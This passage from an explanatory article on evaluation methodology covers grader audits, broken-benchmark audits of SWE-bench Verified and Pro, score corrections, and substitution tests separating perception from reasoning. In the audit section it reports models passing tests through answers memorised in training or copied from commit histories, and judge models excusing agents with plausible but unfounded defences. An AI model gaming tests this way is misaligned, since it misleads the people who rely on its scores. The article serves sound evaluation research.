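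Checking that a grader accepts the reference solution is not enough, because a grader that passes everything would accept it too. *Veritas* (2026) tested the official graders of several benchmarks by giving them altered solutions. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, the graders for 36 of the 106 audited tasks still gave full marks to the reference solution with one piece missing. In Agents' Last Exam, which has a separate grading program for each task, the programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. Overly lenient graders were more common than overly strict ones, but the model that grades answers for MCP-Atlas rejected a correct paraphrase on 47 of 500 tasks. An evaluator should therefore also test the grader with a different correct solution and at least one solution that is wrong in a way that matters.

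Even when the grader is good and the reference solution is sound, the agent can lack access to something it needs, because the designer may have written the solution using information that the agent never gets. The evaluator has to check from inside the run, with the agent's permissions, that each necessary tool responds and that each necessary fact appears in the output. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, did a practical version of this for 18 software tasks. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes how it built and tested a working environment for each task so that agents did not have to install the dependencies themselves. The evaluator should also check for unintended access, such as an internet connection in a test that is supposed to be isolated.

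The environment can also change while the agent works, so the harness should log the environment's true state alongside what the model saw. In the case of the stale fare, only a copy of the live database from the same moment would show that the lookup tool had returned an old record. *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) extends the log to the grader, recording the submission, the final state of the environment, and which stages of the grading ran. In coding benchmarks, the hidden tests may come as a set of changes to the code. These can conflict with the agent's changes, and the transcript alone would make that look like an ordinary failure.

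Some tests give different results on the same work. To find them, the evaluator should grade one submission several times without rerunning the agent, because a new run produces new work, which could itself change the verdict. *Veritas* found that the MCP-Atlas grader changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of the 500 tasks. A few repeats catch only the most inconsistent tests. If a test wrongly fails a correct submission one time in ten, the evaluator will miss the problem when all five of five gradings agree, which has probability 0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.59. With 20 gradings, the chance of missing it falls to about 12%. It also helps to grade a failed submission again in a freshly built environment, because if it then passes, the old environment probably caused the failure.

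Finally, someone has to read a sample of the runs. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends distrusting a recorded failure when the run shows that the agent completed the task and the grader missed it. This requires screenshots, which can also confirm that the agent failed. In one run on WorkArena, a benchmark of office software, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the screen kept showing "No Results", and the audit classed this as a genuine failure. Reading runs can also reveal faults that no test of the grader would find, such as a simulated customer giving the wrong booking number.

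Someone who only reads the agent's work can miss errors in it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) notes that wrong units in results, for example, may be noticed only when someone recomputes a number from the agent's code. The paper's automated judge can rerun calculations that take little compute, and it must cite line numbers, file names or exact values so that its claims can be checked.

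The sample should include runs the grader passed, because a lenient grader passes bad work, and an evaluator who reads only failed runs will never see it.

### Deciding whether the task or the agent is at fault

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Hu, Shukla and Huang, ICLR 2026 workshop) studies how reliably people and models can tell whether a coding agent failed because of its own limitations or because of a defect in the task. Task defects include ambiguous specifications, broken environments and flaky tests, which pass or fail unpredictably.

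Human annotators on a software engineering benchmark reached an agreement of κ = 0.929. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Another version of *Verifying the Verifiers* covers two benchmarks, with 158 items and agreement above 0.84. The rate of task defects differed significantly between the two, so the rate on one benchmark does not reliably predict the rate on another.

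These high figures show that annotators apply the categories in the same way, but they can all be wrong if a fault is hard to see. The figures also concern a broad division between task and agent, and there's no reason to expect the same agreement on whether a model misread a record or reasoned badly about it.

Hu and colleagues then automated the decision with AutoTriage, a language-model agent that acts as the judge. It can investigate a failed run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it executes code, runs tests and analyses error logs. They tested three models, each with text only, as an agent with read-only access, and with the full sandbox. GPT-5.2 Codex with the full sandbox did best, at κ = 0.833, or about 90% of the human figure. How much executing code helped depended on the model, so an evaluator can't assume that a sandbox will improve a given judge.

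The weaker judges blamed the task too often, constructing plausible defences of the agent instead of looking for the root cause. This is worse than random error because the mistakes all go in the same direction, so a vote among several weak judges would not cancel them out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* likewise warns that combining automated readers does not alone make attribution reliable, and it leaves the final decision to a person. When developers train a model on its failures, Hu and colleagues point out, treating task defects as agent errors corrupts the training. A judge that excuses the agent too often would instead discard failures the model could have learned from.

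Precise definitions make it harder to excuse an agent without good grounds. *RoadmapBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents upgrade software from one version to another, separates four kinds of task defect:

- The instructions omit a behaviour that the task requires.
- A test is stricter than the instructions warrant.
- The environment lacks a dependency or setting that the task needs.
- The program that runs the tests weights or groups them wrongly.

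The first of these still requires judgement. Instructions for real software never mention everything, and a competent engineer works out much of the rest from the surrounding code. An omission is a defect if the agent could not reasonably have inferred what was missing.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check whether its fix is correct. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and removing those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

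OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many faults had survived. The audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't mention. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

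In one problem, the task is to make a diagramming tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a working fix that uses another name fails with an import error. Another problem comes from a change that fixed three faults in a mathematical function, all of which are tested, although only one is in the description. OpenAI's models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

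The audit covered problems that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* nevertheless gave it as a share of the benchmark's tasks. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark either, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

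If no agent could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, leaving very little room for improvement over the best score reported at the time, 80.9%. But some agents do pass such problems, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that was not an explicit requirement in the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the parameter in training, from the software's release notes. A model that has seen the answer in training can pass a test that would reject most correct solutions, which is another reason to read transcripts of successful runs.

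OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigator agents then examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five engineers looked at each flagged task, and 249 were classed as broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

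Two features of the method are worth copying. The investigator agents could inspect the rest of the code and run the tests, which helped them distinguish ordinary vagueness from missing requirements. The engineers also formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis, so it was less likely to influence them.

Both reviews covered only the tasks the filter had flagged, so they could not find faults in the other 445. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an independent audit of the whole set that found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's totals are higher partly because they include tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. The investigator agents judged this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the public tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. Without those tasks, OpenAI's totals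 fall to about 23% and 25%.

The best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks, or about 587. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were sound, so at least 56 of those passes must have come on broken tasks. Some were probably incomplete fixes that passed lenient tests, and others may have been copied. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

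### Removing broken tasks from the score

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and fails 40, and the evaluator finds that 12 of the failures come from broken tasks. To diagnose the agent, the evaluator should set those 12 aside and look for the causes of the other 28. An evaluator who attributed all 40 failures to reasoning would be wrong about at least 30% of them.

Correcting the score is harder. The agent scores 60% with every task kept and 68.2% (60 passes out of 88) with the 12 broken tasks removed. The agent hasn't changed, but a reader comparing the new score with an old one could mistake the correction for progress. Albayaydh and colleagues warn readers to distinguish real gains in capability from corrections of earlier measurement errors.

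The 68.2% is probably also too high, because the evaluator looked for broken tasks only among the failures. The 60 passes may include broken tasks that the agent passed through a lenient test, a remembered answer or luck. At the airline desk, one of these could be a task whose faulty answer key required a forbidden cancellation. Suppose a check of the passes finds eight broken tasks.

| Tasks counted | Passed | Total | Score |
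|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 60 | 100 | 60.0% |
| Without the 12 broken tasks that the agent failed | 60 | 88 | 68.2% |
| Without all 20 broken tasks | 52 | 80 | 65.0% |

In general, let *N* be the number of tasks, *S* the number of passes, *f* the number of broken tasks among the failures and *p* the number among the passes. Removing only the failed ones overstates the score on sound tasks by

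*p*(*N* − *f* − *S*) / [(*N* − *f*)(*N* − *f* − *p*)]

where *N* − *f* − *S* is the number of genuine failures. Here that is 8 × 28 / (88 × 80), or 3.2 percentage points. The result can't be negative, and it is zero only if no broken task is among the passes or the agent has no genuine failures.

Removing broken tasks only when the agent failed them inflates its score. In an extreme case, if every grader in the benchmark passed or failed work at random with equal probability, an agent would pass about half the tasks whatever it did. Removing the tasks it failed would then raise its score to 100%.

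A judge that too readily attributes failures to the task adds to the bias. If the judge also wrongly excluded seven of the 28 genuine failures, the evaluator would report 60 out of 81, or 74.1%.

Checking every pass may take too much work, but a random sample can give a rough estimate of how many were on broken tasks. If the evaluator reads 15 of the 60 passes and finds two on broken tasks, the best estimate is eight in all, which gives the 65% in the table. Because the sample is so small, the true number could be as low as two or a little over 20, so the corrected score could be anywhere from roughly 57% to 67%.

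Repairing a task is better than removing it, because broken tasks may not be typical. Designers have more chances to leave something out of long tasks with many requirements, so removing the broken tasks may make a benchmark easier than intended. The evaluator has to run the agent again if the repair changed the instructions or the environment, but can just regrade the old work if only the grader changed.

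An evaluator comparing several agents should remove the same tasks from every agent's results, and should not choose which tasks to check for faults based on which agent failed them. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because o3 had trouble with them. Removing the faulty ones from every model's results would probably raise o3's score more than the score of a model that failed different problems, because nobody checked those other problems for faults.

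## Testing perception by correcting the input

Once the task, the tools and the grader have passed their checks, the evaluator still has to find out whether the model misread its input or reasoned badly from it. A substitution test can often separate the two. The evaluator keeps the task the same, gives the model a correct or clearer description of the input, and measures how much the success rate rises:

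gain = P(success | corrected input) − P(success | original input)

An evaluator could run the case of the mother's cancelled ticket 20 times with the screen alone and 20 times with a plain transcription added: mother, basic economy, no insurance; daughter, flexible fare. If the transcription almost eliminates the forbidden cancellations, the agent had probably been misreading the screen. If they continue even with the facts in plain text, bad reasoning becomes the better explanation.

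The transcription must match what a careful reader would see. Writing "not eligible" beside the mother's name would do the reasoning for the agent. Leaving out the daughter's row would remove a distraction, so any improvement might not come from better reading.

### Describing one image at a time

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Many researchers treat ARC as a test of pure reasoning. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* that vision-language models, which take images as well as text, do badly on such puzzles mainly because they misperceive the images.

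Their experiment has two stages. In the first, a model describes each image in words, prompted to focus on features people notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. It sees only one image at a time, so it can't compare the grids in a pair and include the rule in its description. In the second stage, a model tries to solve the whole puzzle with the descriptions added. This two-stage process is compared with a model that tries to solve the puzzle from the images in a single step.

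The experiments used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids. In Bongard-LOGO, the model decides whether a new drawing shares a concept with a group of examples. In ACRE, the model sees which objects make a board light up and predicts what new combinations will do. When the same model wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzles, the success rate rose by 11 to 13 points on all three sets.

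| Puzzles | Model | Single step | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |

The Mini-ARC percentages correspond to 12 and 30 puzzles solved out of 149. With so few puzzles, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 20 points, but it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues then kept a weak model, LLaVA-1.5, as the solver on ACRE and had the stronger GPT-4o write the descriptions. Success rose from 34.5% to 82.5%, not far below the 93% that GPT-4o scored alone in a single step. They conclude that the gap between the two models on ACRE is mostly due to perception.

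They attribute the same-model gains solely to perception, arguing that the descriptions don't make the rule any easier to find. This claim is too strong, because writing a description also gives the model more computation before it answers, which can help by itself. A useful control would have the model write something equally long about each image without describing its contents. Extra computation doesn't explain the stronger-model result as easily, because LLaVA-1.5 had descriptions to work from in both conditions and only the model that wrote them changed.

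### Errors hidden behind earlier errors

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and sorted the failures into four kinds. A model could misperceive the examples, infer the wrong rule from them, misperceive the test image, or apply the right rule wrongly. If it went wrong in more than one way, only the earliest error counted. By this method, they attribute about 80% of failures to perception. These are the figures for 50 Mini-ARC puzzles:

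| Result | Single step | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Misperceived the examples | 38 | 22 |
| Inferred the wrong rule | 4 | 9 |
| Misperceived the test image | 1 | 2 |
| Applied the rule wrongly | 1 | 4 |
| Solved | 6 | 13 |

Perception errors fell from 39 to 24, but the model solved only seven more puzzles because reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may have made the reasoning slightly harder by giving the model more text to take in. But most of the rise more likely came from puzzles where the model would have failed to find or apply the rule anyway. Those failures were previously counted as perception errors because the model was also misreading the images.

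Among the puzzles where the model got past perception, its reasoning failed on 5 of 11 in the single-step runs and 13 of 26 with descriptions, or about half in both conditions. The first column has few reasoning errors mostly because the model rarely got far enough to make one.

By this rough estimate, perfecting a model's perception alone would let it solve about half of the Mini-ARC puzzles, while perfecting its reasoning alone would let it solve at most 11 of the 50 (22%). Perception is still the larger obstacle, as Wang and colleagues claim, but correcting it would leave many reasoning failures. The estimate of half may also be too high, because the puzzles a model perceives correctly are probably the simpler ones.

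The models reasoned better on the other two sets. On Bongard-LOGO, GPT-4o's reasoning failed on only 6 of the 68 puzzles it read correctly in a single step, and on 14 of 87 with descriptions. On ACRE, when LLaVA-1.5 worked from GPT-4o's descriptions, the perception errors disappeared and reasoning errors rose only from 7 to 9.

Counting only the earliest error in each run will always inflate perception's share of failures in a comparison like this, because perception comes first and every run in which both go wrong counts as a perception failure. Suppose a model misperceives half of its puzzles and, independently, would reason badly on half. It fails three quarters of them. The earliest-error rule attributes two thirds of those failures to perception and one third to reasoning, although the model is equally bad at both.

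### Why the order of corrections matters

Hidden errors also affect the substitution test, because the gain from correcting one error depends on which others remain. For example, an agent that works from screenshots of a booking site might succeed on 20% of its tasks unaided. The evaluator can give it a correct description of each screen, a correct plan (as in the next section's customer-service example), or both.

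| | Agent's own plan | Correct plan |
|---|---|---|
| Original screenshots | 20% | 40% |
| Correct description | 50% | 95% |

Correcting perception raises the success rate by 30 points if the agent makes its own plan (50 − 20), but by 55 points if it already has a correct one (95 − 40). Giving the agent a correct plan raises the rate by 20 points if perception is left uncorrected (40 − 20) and by 45 if it is corrected (95 − 50). Two evaluators with the same agent and the same four success rates can therefore disagree about its main problem. An evaluator who corrects the screens first and then the plan will report 30 points for perception and 45 for planning, and will probably call planning the main problem. One who corrects the plan first will report 20 points for planning and 55 for perception, and will probably call perception the main problem.

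This happens because some tasks need both corrections. If the two gains added up, the agent would reach 70% with both. The other 25 points appear only when the screens and the plan are both correct, and each evaluator credits all 25 to the correction they applied second.

A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it shares out a joint payoff among the players who produced it. It averages the gain from each correction over every order in which the corrections could be made. With two corrections:

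perception = ½ × [(50 − 20) + (95 − 40)] = 42.5 points

planning = ½ × [(40 − 20) + (95 − 50)] = 32.5 points

These add up to 75, the whole rise from 20% to 95%, with the 25 shared points split evenly. The even split is a convention, and the data don't show that perception accounts for half of those points. The 30 and the 20 are the relevant figures for a developer with time to fix only one thing, but the 55 matters more if a better planner is coming anyway. Publishing all four success rates is best, because readers can calculate the average from them but can't work backward from the average to the rates.

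The method extends to more than two components, but each added component doubles the number of combinations to test. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to agents, using a small model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, planning had a Shapley value of −0.029, meaning that adding it lowered accuracy by about 3 points on average. A component that helps on average can still lower accuracy in a particular combination. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, memory had a slightly positive value, but adding it to the best combination lowered accuracy by a point. All five components together scored 24%, compared with 43% for the best three.

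*Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) calculated Shapley values for an agent's planning, reasoning and action modules. On algebra problems, the values correlated fairly well (0.67 to 0.81) with a second model's ratings of each module's work. This is some evidence that the values track quality, but the second model may have made mistakes in its ratings.

The ACRE experiment has the same two-by-two shape, but some of it is missing.

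| | LLaVA-1.5 solves | GPT-4o solves |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 describes | 34.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o describes | 82.5% | 93% (in a single step) |

Without the top right cell, the effect of better reasoning alone is unknown. If GPT-4o had scored 90% from LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, the Shapley value would be 33 points for reasoning and 25.5 for perception, which would reverse the conclusion. Reasoning has the larger value whenever the missing score is above 82.5%.

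The error labels suggest that the missing figure would be much lower. In the sample of 50 puzzles where LLaVA-1.5 did both jobs, it failed at perception on 25, and a better solver working from the same faulty descriptions would probably not solve many of those. If the missing figure is 50%, perception accounts for 45.5 points and reasoning for 13. Wang and colleagues are therefore probably right about ACRE, although it would be better to run the test, with a small change to the method. Their second stage gives the solver the images along with the descriptions, so the images would have to be withheld to keep GPT-4o from reading them itself.

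### How much of the reasoning a description does

Describing each image in isolation prevents the describer from revealing the rule, but the describer still solves part of the puzzle. In one example from Wang and colleagues, a 2×2 block in the corner of the grid indicates how far to rotate a green shape. A description that mentions "a green shape" and "a 2×2 block in the corner" has already divided the grid into the two objects that matter, which a solver starting from 25 separate cells would have to discover itself.

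Whether that counts as perception depends partly on how perception is defined. Wang and colleagues define it as recognising the meaningful objects in an image, which is reasonable because Chollet designed ARC on the assumption that solvers already see the world in terms of objects. But someone who thinks that finding the right objects is a large part of abstract reasoning will read the same gains as evidence of poor reasoning. The question hardly arises for an airline's screens, because the rows and columns already mark out the facts.

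Evaluators can avoid the problem by giving the model the exact contents of the image without picking out any objects. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler ARC-style tasks. They gave the models each task once as images and once as rows of numbers, in which each number stands for a colour.

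| Model | Images | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.6% | 77.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.2% | 60.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 66.0% |

People who saw the images got 73%. The models gained 55 to 72 points, far more than the 12 points gained on Mini-ARC from GPT-4o's own descriptions. The puzzles and models are different, but one likely reason for the larger gains is that the numbers are always right, whereas a model's descriptions can be wrong.

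Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had used. When o3 was given images and could run Python code, it stated the rule that the designers intended on 40.0% of tasks but produced the correct grid on only 29.2%. So on at least one task in ten, it found the rule but still got the answer wrong. A grader that checks only the final grid would fail these runs along with the ones where o3 never found the rule. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which caused some of the wrong answers.

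The numbers can also help by allowing shortcuts the designers didn't intend. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. This fits the examples, but the order of the colour numbers is arbitrary and doesn't exist in the images. About 27% of o3's correct answers from numbers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's, although many of the people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Some of the gain from numbers therefore probably comes from new shortcuts. An evaluator could check by randomly reassigning the numbers to colours and seeing whether success falls.

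Exact input doesn't make the puzzles easy either. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks of this kind and gave them as rows of numbers to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. No model got all ten test grids right on more than 24% of tasks, so a single correct answer is weak evidence that a model has understood the rule. Qwen scored 83% on tasks about the centre of a grid and 33% on counting tasks.

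Some of these failures may be perceptual, even though there were no images to misread. A model that receives a grid as a string of numbers still has to work out which cells lie above one another, and a vertical line is much less obvious in that form. Wang and colleagues note that people also find the puzzles far harder as numbers than as pictures. A model that miscounts the objects in a grid may have reasoned badly or failed to find the objects.

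This affects how to read ARC scores. Wang and colleagues set out to explain why ARC is easy for people and hard for models. That is no longer true of the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, on which Beger and colleagues report that reasoning models have overtaken people. An early version of o3 had already scored 76% or 88%, depending on how much computation it used, while people averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, the same model's score can vary greatly with its harness.

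The two groups also disagree about how the benchmark is normally used. Wang and colleagues write that most frontier models attempt it as vision-language models, while Beger and colleagues find that nearly all evaluations, including the official competitions, present the grids as numbers. If Beger and colleagues are right, misread images can't explain the published ARC scores. Wang and colleagues' experiments would then show what happens when models have to solve such puzzles from pictures, which is still useful for testing agents that work from screenshots.

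ARC puzzles can be solved without language. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained a vision network to turn one grid image directly into another, and it solved 60.4% of ARC-AGI-1. This makes it plausible that much of what ARC measures is visual, but it isn't evidence about where a language model goes wrong, because the network solves the puzzles differently.

The figures for LLaVA-1.5 (2023) and GPT-4o (2024) shouldn't be applied to current agents, because a gain measured on one model is weak evidence about its successors. The 2025 models that Beger and colleagues tested still had great trouble with images, but they are no longer current either.

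### Giving computer-use agents the correct locations

A computer-use agent reads screenshots and acts by clicking and typing. To press a button, it has to choose the button and then give its coordinates. The second step is called grounding. A wrong click might come from choosing the wrong button or from giving the wrong coordinates for the right one. To tell which, a substitution test supplies the correct locations and leaves the choice to the agent.

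*GUI-360°* (2025) does this for single steps in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. In one condition, the model sees a screenshot and gives the next action, with coordinates if it involves a click. In the other, it also gets a list of the buttons, menus and fields on the screen, taken from the software that Windows provides for screen readers. These elements are numbered on the screenshot, and the model picks one by its number. A step counts as correct only if the action, its details and the decision to continue or stop all match a reference.

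| Model | Screenshot only | With exact locations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8% | 39.2% |
| o3 | 17.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5 | 8.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 17.5% | 14.2% |

With screenshots alone, o3 seems about six times as good as GPT-4o. When given exact locations, the four OpenAI models score within five points of one another, so most of the difference between them came from how well they found things on the screen. This is supported by a separate test in *GUI-360°*, which gave each model the reasoning behind the correct step and asked only where to click. GPT-5 found the right place 25% of the time and o3 30%.

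The remaining failures, more than 60% of steps, are not necessarily bad decisions. There is often more than one sensible next step in Word, but the test accepts only the reference step, so a model that takes another route to the same result loses marks. The reference steps came from successful runs by agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had the same list of elements. The list may help partly because the model then works from the same information as the agents it has to match.

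Correct information can lower accuracy, as it did for Qwen on Excel, where accuracy fell from 12.8% to 3.6%. An Excel screen in this benchmark has about 410 elements on average, and a list that long may be more than a small model can use. If a substitution brings no gain, perception may still be the problem, so the evaluator should try a shorter or clearer form of the same facts before ruling out perception.

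The list can also be wrong. In an example from *SCUBA* (2025), a benchmark for agents that use Salesforce's business software, the program that listed the elements missed the "Add" button, so an agent that could choose only from the list could not finish the task. Using the list to rule out a perception failure had created an access failure. Evaluators should therefore check the corrected input just as they check the tools.

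Single steps also don't show how much correct locations would improve a whole run. Some missed clicks only waste time, while others make the run fail. Another agent in *SCUBA* kept missing its target but hit it at step 34. GTA1, a computer-use agent, uses one model to plan and another to find coordinates. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) reports that in 23% of GTA1's failed runs, the planner chose the right step but the second model kept giving the wrong coordinates. Correct coordinates would get those runs past that step, but some would surely fail later, so 23% is closer to an upper limit on the share of failed runs that would succeed if this kind of error were fixed.

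Planning seems to have become the more common problem for agents with good grounding. *Agent S2* (2025), which describes an agent with a specialised model for finding coordinates, reports more planning failures than grounding failures, whereas earlier work had found grounding to be a main cause of failure. As with the puzzles, part of the shift may come from runs that would once have failed at grounding but now get far enough to fail at planning.

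In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, on OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 long desktop tasks. Their agent uses code to read and change the underlying files and application data, and hands the few steps that need a screen to a helper. Its success rate was 26.9%, compared with 20.6% for an ordinary screenshot-based harness. Of the 79 tasks that it didn't complete perfectly, they attribute 38 to reasoning, by far the largest group, and they conclude that the bottleneck has moved from perception to reasoning.

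The experiment supports this only in part, because the new harness also checks the saved result and manages the agent's memory differently. One of the experiment's variations gives a better comparison, because the main agent went back to operating the screen itself while the other parts stayed in place. Success then fell to 18.5%, so working from the data seems to raise success by about 8 points. This comparison still doesn't isolate perception, since using code changes how the agent acts as well as what it sees. The 38 failures also aren't all reasoning failures in the strict sense, because the category includes misread instructions.

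Reading the data directly also corrects both perception failures and access failures, in which the agent never had the information it needed. For example, a spreadsheet cell that displays 1,240 may hold that number or a formula that produces it, and the screenshot looks the same either way. If an agent working from the screenshot mistakes one for the other, that is an access failure. A test of perception alone would have to limit the corrected input to what was visible on the screen.

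Current models still have trouble with perception in physical tasks. *Show-Harness* (2026) used general vision-language models to control a robot arm and found that planning was not the main obstacle. In a task that involved placing a chess piece, most errors were in gripping the piece and putting it down precisely. Marking the target's position in the image improved performance, so at least some of those errors came from the model locating the target inaccurately.

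## Testing execution by changing what the agent must carry out

An evaluator can also keep the input the same and change what the agent has to do with it. The evaluator can let the agent act directly where it would normally have to act through someone else, or give it a correct plan to carry out. At the airline desk, that plan could be to close the request without a change because the ticket doesn't qualify. If the agent still makes forbidden cancellations at the same rate, working out the right answer was probably not the problem.

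Researchers who run such tests use "execution" to mean carrying out a plan, often over many steps. In the airline desk example, an execution failure meant only that the model had chosen the right action but issued it wrongly. If a model follows a plan of a thousand additions and gets one sum wrong, these researchers would call that an execution failure. It is also a small reasoning failure, because the model drew a conclusion that its information didn't support. Some of the disagreement among these researchers comes from their choice of word.

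### When only the customer can touch the phone

τ²-bench tests agents on customer service for airlines, retail and telecom. In a typical telecom task, the customer has no mobile data. The agent can look up the account and switch on roaming, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode or read the phone's status bar. A second language model plays the customer and uses 30 tools to operate a simulated phone, while the agent has 13 tools. The grader checks the final state, for example whether the phone is connected.

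Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, compared three settings on 114 of these tasks, using two models from April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini:

- *Default*: the agent and the customer each use their own tools, and the agent has to talk the customer through the steps on the phone.
- *No-User*: there is no customer. The agent gets a ticket that summarises the problem and the criteria for success, and it controls all the tools.
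- *Oracle Plan*: the customer is back, but the agent gets the sequence of tool calls that solves the problem, including the customer's calls.

The success rate was 18 percentage points lower in Default than in No-User for GPT-4.1, and 25 points lower for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks in Default, so it must have solved about 52% in No-User, where it controlled everything. Both models also did better with the Oracle Plan than in Default, and o4-mini gained more from it. Barres and colleagues suggest that o4-mini makes better use of a plan, but it may instead have lost more Default runs to bad planning.

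The three settings fill three cells of a two-by-two table.

| | Agent finds the plan | Agent receives the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works through the customer | Default | Oracle Plan |
| Agent controls all the tools | No-User | Not tested |

The untested combination would isolate execution best, because the agent would have nothing to plan and nobody to persuade. Without that result, we also cannot tell how much the two gains overlap. The same problem arises with the order of corrections described for perception and planning.

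When Barres and colleagues replaced the agent's rulebook with a more detailed step-by-step version, both models did slightly better in Default and No-User but worse with the Oracle Plan. They guess that two sets of instructions confused the models.

### What the No-User setting isolates

The agents did much worse in Default, where they had to work through a customer, than in No-User. Barres and colleagues say that this comparison separates "pure reasoning failures" from failures of communication and shared control, but removing the customer changes several things at once.

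The ticket gives the agent information it would otherwise have to get from the customer. If a customer in Default never mentions being abroad, the agent may not think of roaming, and the run fails because the agent lacked that fact. The agent can also use the success criteria to decide when to stop. It has less to misunderstand because it reads the phone's state directly from a tool instead of relying on the customer's description.

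Other changes make the task harder. In No-User, the agent chooses from 43 tools and must write every call itself, including the ones the customer used to make. A run can still fail because of a malformed call or a misread tool output, so a No-User failure isn't necessarily a reasoning failure.

Giving the agent the ticket in Default would show how much of the drop comes from missing information. Replacing the customer with a simple program that follows the agent's instructions exactly and reports the results verbatim would show how much comes from the difficulty of dealing with a person.

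The gap between No-User and Default is about 30 to 40 points on short tasks and less than 20 on long ones. Barres and colleagues take this as a hint that communication is not the only bottleneck. They are right, because success falls on long tasks even without a customer. But having to work through the customer still eliminates nearly all of the successes on tasks that need more than seven actions. Default success is close to zero on these tasks, so the gap is almost the whole No-User success rate and has to shrink as that rate falls. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that communication matters less on long tasks.

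### Mistakes by the simulated customer

The customer, not the agent, causes some of the failures in Default. Two annotators read each conversation in a sample where GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer, and looked for mistakes by the customer. They called a mistake critical if it made the task impossible, for example by contradicting the customer's own goal.

| Desk | Conversations | With critical errors | With harmless errors |
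|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 100 | 13 (13%) | 34 (34%) |
| Retail | 50 | 6 (12%) | 14 (28%) |
| Telecom | 50 | 3 (6%) | 5 (10%) |

The original table lists three critical errors on the telecom desk and the main text gives 6%, so the table's caption, which reports none, is probably wrong.

The simulated customer's critical errors, which affected 6% of runs, explain only a little of the drop from No-User to Default. If they occurred at random, GPT-4.1 would have scored about 36% without them instead of 34%. Even if every affected run would otherwise have succeeded, they would account for only 6 of the 18 points. The sample is small, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, but random errors at that rate would still account for only about 7 points.

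The telecom customer is more reliable, probably because its tools constrain it. It can check on the simulated phone whether airplane mode is on, while the airline customer has only written instructions. The airline customer's critical error rate of 13% means about one run in eight failed whatever the agent did.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

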